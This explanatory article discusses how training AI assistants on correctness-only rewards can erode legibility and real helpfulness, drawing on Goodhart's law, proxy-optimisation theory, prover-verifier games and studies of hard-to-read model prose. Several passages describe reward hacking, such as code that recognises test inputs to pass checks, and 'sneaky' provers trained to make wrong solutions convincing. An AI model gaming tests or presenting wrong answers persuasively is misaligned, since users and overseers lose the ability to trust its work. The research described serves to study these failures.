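# When AI assistants are optimised for correct answers instead of adequate help

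## Correctness scores, adequate help and what optimisation does to a proxy

AI assistants are language models that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for users. Developers increasingly train and rank them on scores that a computer can calculate, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the key or whether a program passes its tests. Such a score is a *correctness metric*, because it depends only on whether the output passes a check. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of their actual goal. The goal here is help, which also depends on whether a person can follow the answer, check it and act on it.

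Suppose someone owes $6,000 on a credit card that charges 1.5% interest a month. They can pay $150 a month, and they ask an assistant how long the debt will take to clear. One reply gives the formula n = −ln(1 − iP/A) / ln(1 + i), substitutes the three numbers and ends with "62 months". Another also gives 62 months, but adds that $90 of the first payment goes on interest, which the user can check against the next statement, and that paying $200 a month would clear the debt in 41 months and save about $1,200. A program that checks only whether the number of months is 62 gives both replies full marks. Most people with a credit card could use only the second, because the first gives them no way to tell whether the formula is the right one and doesn't help them decide what to pay.

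*Adequate help* is help that leaves the user able to do, decide or understand what they came for, given their knowledge and time. Adequacy therefore depends on the reader as much as on the reply. An actuary in a hurry, for example, might well prefer the formula. A program that only compares the reply with an answer key can't measure adequacy, because it has no information about the reader.

### How a correctness score gets into an assistant

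A developer turns a base model, a network that has learned to continue text, into an assistant in several steps. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published one such recipe in full, with the data and code, in *Tülu 3*. The models are two years old, but few developers disclose this much.

The developer first collects questions with good replies, written by people or other models, and trains the network to imitate those replies word by word. Because the examples are whole replies, the network copies their clarity as well as their correctness.

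The developer next trains the assistant on preferences. In RLHF, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert and colleagues mostly used direct preference optimisation, which needs less computation because it learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. At this stage, a reader's impression of the whole reply still counts, for better or worse.

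Lambert and colleagues named the last step *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model receives a problem and writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards a result, followed by a final answer. A program extracts that answer and compares it with the known one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the reward at 1 for a match and 0 for anything else; Lambert and colleagues used 10 and 0. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more probable. Lambert and colleagues trained on about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics and half instructions with constraints that a program could verify. Their objective was the expected reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved from those of the starting model. A small β lets the outputs move a long way if doing so raises the reward.

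RLVR has since become the dominant way to train reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Part of the attraction is that a fixed checker replaces the learned and fallible reward model. But the check covers very little. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, the objective reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer, so a clear derivation and an opaque one earn the same. (The reward does affect how models write their reasoning, which bears on whether anyone can check a maths solution.)

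*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes human labels, AI labels and program checks as proxy rewards. It counts a proxy as misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective would. The checker fails this test in the mildest way on the credit-card replies, because it gives them the same score although the user prefers one.

Even without RLVR, developers can optimise for correctness by using benchmarks, the standard test sets on which they report results, to choose between models. Lambert and colleagues used a suite of twelve scores during development, ten of which compare the output with an answer key, a checkable constraint or a set of program tests. During RLVR, the team evaluated a saved copy of the model every 40 to 100 training steps and kept the one that did best on this suite. Customers do something similar when they pick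 a model from a leaderboard. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) list repeated selection of this kind among the ways benchmark pressure affects a model, along with fine-tuning aimed at benchmarks and the pull of public leaderboards. They add that choosing between finished copies is a different process from training on a reward, and that the two should not be assumed to have the same effects.

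### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The broader, popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that people have stretched the term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they separate four mechanisms. Each involves a goal G, which the person choosing cannot observe directly, and a metric M, which they can.

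In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise. If a lab tests forty copies of a model on a maths benchmark and keeps the top scorer, it selects partly for skill and partly for lucky guesses, so the winner will tend to do worse on fresh problems than on the benchmark. The winner is probably still better than most of the others, which makes this variant the mildest, though Manheim and Garrabrant also consider it unavoidable because no practical metric is exact.

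*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. The metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but optimisation pushes beyond them to cases where it does not. For instance, right answers and readable explanations may tend to go together among ordinary replies. Hard training on right answers can lead a model to produce kinds of text that were rare or absent among those replies, and there the association may fail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. An assistant has three possible replies, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature on which the rare reply scores highly, so it assigns rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model looks fine in everyday use because it ranks the two common replies correctly.

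RLHF then multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Average acceptability starts at 0.74. It rises to 0.82 when λ is 0.1, because the assistant gives the best reply more often. It drops to 0.55 when λ is 0.005, and approaches 0.4 as λ shrinks further and the rare reply comes to dominate. Light optimisation against this reward model therefore improves the assistant, but heavy optimisation makes it worse than it was at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law) depends on how the discrepancies between the measure and the goal are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not very rare.

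Answer length is the standard example of the *causal* variant, in which the metric and the goal are correlated but raising the metric does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that a reward model may therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and that an assistant trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better.

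*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. An assistant might similarly be rewarded for code that passes its tests. It can earn the reward by writing a working program, or by writing one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The second method is *metric gaming*, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. The 2022 paper on reward models set the adversarial variant aside because its models were too weak for such strategies. Ulurmak and Kurban cite later reports by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of frontier models exploiting visible test cases. The other variants require no strategy from the model, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) likewise argues that optimising an incomplete criterion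 can be enough to produce deception.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against assigning a disappointing assistant to one of the four Goodhart categories on sight. The categories offer "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone does not show which mechanism produced it. Long-winded replies could come from a reward model that scored length as if it were quality, from an assistant that learned to use padding as an easy way past a grader, or from imitation of long-winded examples, which involves no Goodhart effect. Distinguishing these causes requires an experiment. If length merely accompanies quality, the longest of a set of existing replies should tend to be good, but making the assistant write longer replies should not improve them.

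Ulurmak and Kurban sort evidence into four levels, from weakest to strongest: a symptom alone, an association between the symptom and repeated selection, experiments that vary the optimisation and measure both proxy and goal, and accounts of the mechanism that survive competing tests. They allow causal language only for the top two levels. They also require a measure of the goal that is not the proxy in another form, which rules out many studies that grade the trained model with the same judge used to train it.

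### What happens to the qualities a proxy leaves out

None of the four variants by itself explains why readability should get *worse* when a developer rewards correctness, since the checker ignores readability but doesn't penalise it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supplies the missing step, which is competition for a limited resource.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value. A cost function that increases in every attribute limits which combinations are feasible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the limit, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

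Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum at the end. The machine could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one also ended in a loss.

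The model also applies to an assistant with only two attributes, correctness and readability. Ten units of effort go into its replies, c on correctness and r on readability, so c + r = 10, and r cannot fall below 0.1. The help a user gets is ln(c) + ln(r). The logarithms represent diminishing returns, since going from one unit to two adds as much help as going from four to eight. They also mean that plenty of one kind of effort cannot make up for almost none of the other. The assistant starts with readable but rather error-prone replies, at c = 2 and r = 8, and the developer then maximises c.

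| Correctness effort c | Readability effort r | Help, ln(c) + ln(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Correctness rises throughout the table. Help rises until c = 5 and then falls, but users remain better off than they were at the start until c = 8. Beyond that point the training has done net harm, and most of the damage comes in the last unit. A team that surveyed its users at c = 5 would truthfully report that optimising correctness had made the assistant more helpful.

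Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is, roughly, that maximising *any* incomplete proxy can drive value arbitrarily low if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is eventually infeasible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value is compact). The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low floor. In the worked example, lowering the floor on r from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces final help from −0.01 to −2.30, and lowering it to 0.001 reduces final help to −4.61.

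They also propose two remedies. The first is to let the machine raise the proxy only in ways that hold every unmentioned attribute constant. This prevents the collapse, but in the worked example it also prevents any improvement, because all ten units are in use from the start and c can rise only if r falls. The second is to keep revising the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as how much value a little more of it adds per unit of resource. At the start the sensitivity of correctness is 1/2 and that of readability is 1/8, so rewarding correctness is right. At c = 5 the two are equal, and a developer who knew this would stop or change the target.

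### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth takes up this model and is less opposed to proxies than the title suggests. Proxies allow people to make decisions when the thing they value is too complicated to measure, and using a proxy is not necessarily a mistake just because it is incomplete. Neth asks under what conditions *proxy failure* happens, where increasing the proxy leaves the goal unimproved or makes it worse.

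The Tülu 3 results give some support to this framing. On the largest model (405 billion parameters), the RLVR stage raised the score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 59.9 to 67.3, and the average over all benchmarks apart from safety from 79.0 to 80.0. Even AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the assistant's reply to a reference reply, rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.4. None of these changes looks like harm, but most of the benchmarks are themselves correctness metrics, and none measures whether a user got anything done. Under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", Lambert and colleagues also report that average scores usually fell when they weakened the penalty on drift in experiments on a smaller model.

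One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it is too weak to show that harm will occur. The theorem only covers what would happen if a floor were low enough, and the actual floor may be high. For example, if a style rule keeps r at 3 or more, maximising c stops at c = 7, where help is 3.04. That is below the best possible 3.22 but above the starting value of 2.77, so optimising the crude proxy has still helped the user.

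The condition is also too strong, since no measure of value with a lower limit can satisfy it. This objection seems more important for assistants, because an unusable reply often does limited harm: the user closes the window and has lost five minutes. Proxies can still fail in such cases. Rescaling help in the worked example to cr/(1 + cr) keeps every allocation's rank and prevents the value from falling below zero. Maximising c still takes the value from 0.94 at the start to a peak of 0.96, then down to 0.50.

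Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when, in the best feasible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach the best state, because by the first theorem it sends all unmentioned features to their floors. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds when some unmentioned feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. Fully maximising the proxy must then leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. With a floor of 0.1, the worked example meets both conditions. With a floor of 3, it meets only Minimal Balance, and the user misses the optimum but still gains.

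The result depends mostly on the assumption that correctness and clarity compete for the same limited effort. If a more capable model can be both correct and clear with effort to spare, a correctness reward fails to raise readability but doesn't force it down. In the credit-card case, the better reply was a few words longer. Experiments are needed to find out whether making replies more legible reduces their accuracy, and the answer may well differ between a loan calculation and a long proof.

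The proof of the first theorem also assumes that the proxy always increases with each attribute it includes. RLVR's reward on a single problem does not, because improving an answer that is already correct does not raise the reward. Optimisation pressure persists only because the model still gets other problems in the training set wrong. A developer can maintain that pressure indefinitely by adding harder problems, which is roughly what competition on benchmarks encourages.

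The theorems also assume that optimisation runs to its limit, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the trouble starts. Real training stops early and penalises drift. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, drop this assumption. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. They suppose that a share λ of an assistant's behaviour follows the evaluation, while the rest follows what the developer values. This λ is unrelated to the one in the RLHF example. An unmeasured quality then keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, less than any measured quality keeps, so it gets too little effort however the training is done. They call this a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that could be fixed.

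But "too little" here means less than the ideal amount. In the worked example, their weights with λ at one half give c = 6.67, r = 3.33 and help of 3.10, which is again better than the start. Users end up worse off than before only when λ passes 0.75. The result therefore gives good grounds for expecting neglect of unmeasured qualities, but much weaker grounds for expecting net harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. Its Goldilocks' Law states that if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy can still raise performance above its present level. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise treat a gap between proxy and goal as a possibility to measure, not an inevitable effect of stronger optimisation.

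The remedy Neth finds most plausible is "chill optimization": build the best proxy available, optimise for it, and stop when things start getting worse. This is less demanding than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, which requires the developer to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state, when the lack of such measurements is what led to the proxy. But someone still has to notice when help starts to fall, and the correctness score can't be used for this, since in the worked example it rises at every step from c = 2 to c = 9.9. Help therefore has to be measured separately. On Neth's account, the most that measurement can be worth is the difference between the best achievable value and the value reached by maximising the proxy. With the floor at 0.1 that difference is 3.23, more than all the help the assistant gave at the start. With the floor at 3 it is only 0.17, and the developer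 might reasonably decide not to measure help at all.

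## Maths solutions that are right but hard to check

Training a model for right answers can make its work harder to check, according to an OpenAI experiment reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school maths, rewarding only the right final answer, and then measured how well people could judge its solutions. They were studying *legibility*, meaning how well a reader can follow a text and tell whether it is right. A legible solution lets the reader verify the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model actually arrived at it.

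### Training on the answer alone

The model came from the GPT-4 family and had already had light training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. In a typical problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. At this stage the model solved the problem in two short lines, working out that Shawna is 9 and then that her father is 45.

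Kirchner and colleagues then applied what is now called RLVR, with a small penalty on drift. Accuracy rose to a high level, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum allowed length and accuracy dropped sharply.

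The paper doesn't establish why the model started solving problems repeatedly. A plausible reason is that a second method can catch a mistake in the first, which raises the chance of a reward, while the extra text carries almost no penalty. This differs a little from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which has a fixed budget of effort. Here the model gains accuracy by writing more, and the reader needs more time to read the result.

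To measure the effect on readers, the team recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The solutions came from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong ones. Contractors could not use calculators or scratch paper. The team asked them to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics. The whole study, which also covered the repaired models described below, produced 15,983 judgements.

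The contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve. A reader who trusts the model on easy questions loses little if the working is messy, but on questions the model often gets wrong, checking the working may be the reader's only protection.

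By Ulurmak and Kurban's standards this is fairly strong evidence, because the experiment varied the amount of optimisation and measured both the proxy and something a user needs. However, the time limit was 45 seconds, so some of the loss may come from length alone, and a reader with more time might have done better. The paper also counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer matches the key. A contractor who rejected a garbled derivation that ended in the right number would presumably have been marked wrong, though many teachers would reject it too.

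Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier and kept a less accurate but more legible model. They know of no principled way to choose the stopping point, and Neth's "chill optimization" has the same difficulty.

### The prover-verifier game

Their fix adapts the *prover-verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The reasoning is that if the weak model can check the strong model's work, perhaps people can too.

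Two properties define success. *Completeness* means that on every problem the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write, even one trained to deceive it. Neural networks won't meet either condition perfectly, so the experiments aim for approximate versions.

Training proceeds in rounds:

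1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the starting model.
2. The prover trains against that verifier. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

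A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. An early sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the possible influence of the seller's relatives. Two rounds later, a solution to a problem about painting a flat is orderly throughout, but it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. With this error, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

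The reward combines correctness with the verifier's score in a slightly odd way. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier gives them an average score of 1. Training subtracts this average, since the raw scores have no fixed scale, and assigns rewards as follows.

| Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
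| Right | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether or not its answer is right. In the helpful role, a right answer with unconvincing working therefore earns less than a wrong answer with fairly convincing working. This departs from the theory behind the game, in which a solution that fits the prover's role should always earn more than one that doesn't.

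Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more natural reward, which equalled the verifier's score when the answer fitted the role and was a fixed penalty otherwise. It worked less well, in their view because helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could succeed by recognising the style without checking the maths. As evidence, they trained a very small classifier to predict which role had produced a solution. Under the reward in the table, the classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart.

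The size of the verifier also matters. The method behaved similarly when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, the prover-verifier training became unstable and the prover ended up weak and illegible. When one such prover was asked the age of Shawna's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations", switched from years to dollars and answered 385. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the work, in which case the prover is rewarded for whatever the verifier happens to score highly.

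Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but its solutions remained hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round. When the two models are so alike, the sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes. A strong verifier may also be able to follow working that a person can't, so training against it does little to make solutions clearer. Kirchner and colleagues don't rule out that they simply chose poor training settings for the extreme sizes.

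### What the repair cost

By the end of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained on correctness alone. This shortfall is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy given up to keep solutions legible. OpenAI reports that the method achieved half the improvement that correctness-only training did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

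A less accurate but more legible assistant is clearly the worse choice for someone who will act on the answer without reading the working. It could easily be the safer choice for someone who will check the working and can discard wrong answers. The maths benchmark doesn't measure this advantage, because it gives no credit for a wrong answer that the reader can catch.

The evidence on the sneaky solutions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It says people became worse at judging them as training went on, which would mean that tricks developed against a small model also work on humans. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since learning would have made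 the later solutions look easier to judge. The main study, which found that the helpful solutions became more legible, assigned samples at random and doesn't have this flaw.

Some separate evidence suggests that the sneaky solutions became subtler. When GPT-4 graded them in small portions, it rated the average portion as more valid in later rounds, while the worst portion remained very poor. The flaws had become more localised, but GPT-4 could still find them.

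These results all come from one set of easy, fairly standardised problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to make its working readable to people.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built such a system. They object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness because it requires every answer to be correct, whereas a model might reasonably get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest. They therefore trained a *solver* on correctness alone, froze it, and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

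The solver and the translator both started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. These models are small and old by current standards. The "faithful" translator must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. A "sneaky" translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, and the rounds alternate.

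On 1,024 test problems, the results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game is less impressive than it looks, because Kim and Lee's version of that game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof. They concede that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also used different models and a different training algorithm from Kirchner and colleagues.

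A more serious problem is that Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They support the claim of better legibility with sample outputs, which became shorter and more structured over the eight rounds. In one rather worrying sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator gives a wordy solution that includes every step. The fully trained one calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The trained *sneaky* translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. A reader checking line by line would find the wrong solution better supported than the right one.

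The reward permits this because it only compares the translator's final answer with the solver's. The prompt asks for the same reasoning, but the training never checks whether the translator has kept it or whether the steps lead to the stated result. This is still grading against an answer key, with the solver's answer in place of the true one. The verifier is supposed to encourage clear working, but in this example it evidently did not do so enough.

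When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a good translation should make the error easier to see. Kim and Lee's reward partly encourages this by penalising the faithful translator for an above-average verifier score when the solver's answer is incorrect. But the penalty for a below-average score is 2, while the penalty for an above-average score cannot exceed about 1.7 because the method compares only four translations at a time. The translator therefore still receives a smaller penalty for presenting a wrong answer convincingly than unconvincingly.

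Separating the solver from the translator has nearly removed the legibility tax on this benchmark, if the tax is measured only in accuracy. But a system that copied out the solver's text unchanged would lose no accuracy either. Until someone measures how well people judge the translations, it is safer to conclude that the problem has moved to the translation step, where the translator may leave out reasoning or present wrong answers convincingly. Each reply also requires a second round of text generation. The design still seems promising, partly because it leaves the solver free to reason however works best. Kirchner and colleagues add that pressure on a model's own reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, which a separate translator might avoid.

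### A proof that is certain but not yet understood

For grade-school problems, the translator can at least aim for a short derivation that everyone knows exists. In research mathematics, nobody can be sure that one exists. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and he published it without an explanatory paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

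The Lean community certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. This is full soundness, which Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate, and the verifier here is a program with no mathematical insight.

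The proof is nonetheless nearly illegible to people. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof is adequate help for someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis holds, but not for a number theorist who wants to use the ideas elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues anticipated this distinction when they wrote that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

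Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge deliberately inflated the written proof as a joke and expects most of the material to prove unnecessary, so its length should not be treated as another effect of training on correct answers. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Sernau's team also produced a "readable" edition that is roughly four times as long, at 300,000 lines, so compressing a proof and making it readable are evidently different tasks.

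Mathematicians have begun translating the Lean proof into prose. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality but does not prove that inequality, and it lists what remains to be written. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Unlike the trained translator in the library example, both authors say which steps are missing. An error in their explanations would not put the theorem in doubt, because the Lean proof does not depend on them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

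## Language that grows harder to read as models are trained on right answers

Like mathematicians, users of coding agents have needed AI systems' work translated. These agents read and edit a software project's files by themselves, and in 2026 many users complained that they could no longer understand the agents' written reports. They nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means "Only owners can merge", since merging and landing a change both mean adding it to the project's main code.

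The example comes from an online translator built by Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the university's *Q and A with the Experts*, Deng explains that expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" already existed in various technical fields. He finds Claude distinctive in how often it uses them, how it combines them and how much it packs into a short statement. Claude can also draw on the vocabulary of many specialities at once, and few readers know them all.

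Much of Claudish is compressed, as people usually say, but the merge message has seven words and its plain version has four. If the only aim had been to save words, the model should have produced the plain version. The original is hard to read because it uses two terms for one action, so a newcomer has to work out whether it states one rule or two.

Deng describes the style without testing what causes it. Two papers from October 2026 look for the cause in training. One compares models' replies with human writing, and the other studies reasoning traces.

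### How nine models write

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have identified many features that make a sentence slower or harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted several of these in text from current models. The table gives examples from their collection.

| Feature | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
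| Word pairs that never occur in a large reference text | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers take longer over words they could not predict |
| Long distance between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | The reader must remember "cat" until "is" |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | No word signals where the clause begins |
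| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader must reinterpret the noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb meant for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal meaning makes no sense |

Programming tools often show failing tests in red, so the first example presumably means that the agent had checked that each new test failed on the old code. Claude Opus 5 used that expression four times in one conversation. But several of the other examples are clear. The features are signs that a text is probably hard to read, and they matter mainly when it contains many of them.

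Clark and colleagues studied nine models at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten casual conversations, fixed bugs in five real software projects and wrote 70 persuasive essays. Five smaller open models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, did some of these tasks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the conversations and coding sessions. The analysis covered only the final message of each turn, the part a user would read.

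The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for conversation, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring school essays. All nine models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs meant for living things. Most also placed related words farther apart, stacked nouns more often and, in conversation, used more object relative clauses without "that".

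These comparisons are weaker than they appear. The results for rare sequences and inanimate subjects depend on the essays, because the researchers had no separate human score for those features in conversation or coding. The essay writers were American pupils in grades 6 to 12, and a good adult journalist might also use more unusual word pairs than these pupils without being harder to read. Subtitles are an odd match too, since film dialogue rarely explains practical tasks.

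A second comparison avoids some of these problems by keeping the content roughly constant. Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it", for example, might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model probably chose it over another wording.

In all three settings, text from almost all of the nine models contained more rare word sequences than paraphrases of it did. It also generally contained more nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives *with* "that" were more common in the paraphrases, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words. The effects were generally smaller in the essays, where stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges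 may encourage more compression than a single reply.

Translation programs favour common wording, so they would probably make most texts plainer. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the average effect. The round trip had little or no effect on rare sequences in text from the Llama models or the Olmo base model. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model, which showed an effect as large as the frontier models did. This is suggestive, because the three models are closely related and the last has had the most training in reasoning. But they differ in more than the reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

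The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Evidently, a new model does not have to show more of the harder style than its predecessor.

Clark and colleagues did not test whether people understood the text, so their study can show that models favour constructions that tend to slow readers down, but not how much time or understanding a programmer loses. Kirchner and colleagues' maths experiment is more direct evidence on that question, although it used much older models.

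### What happens when every word has a price

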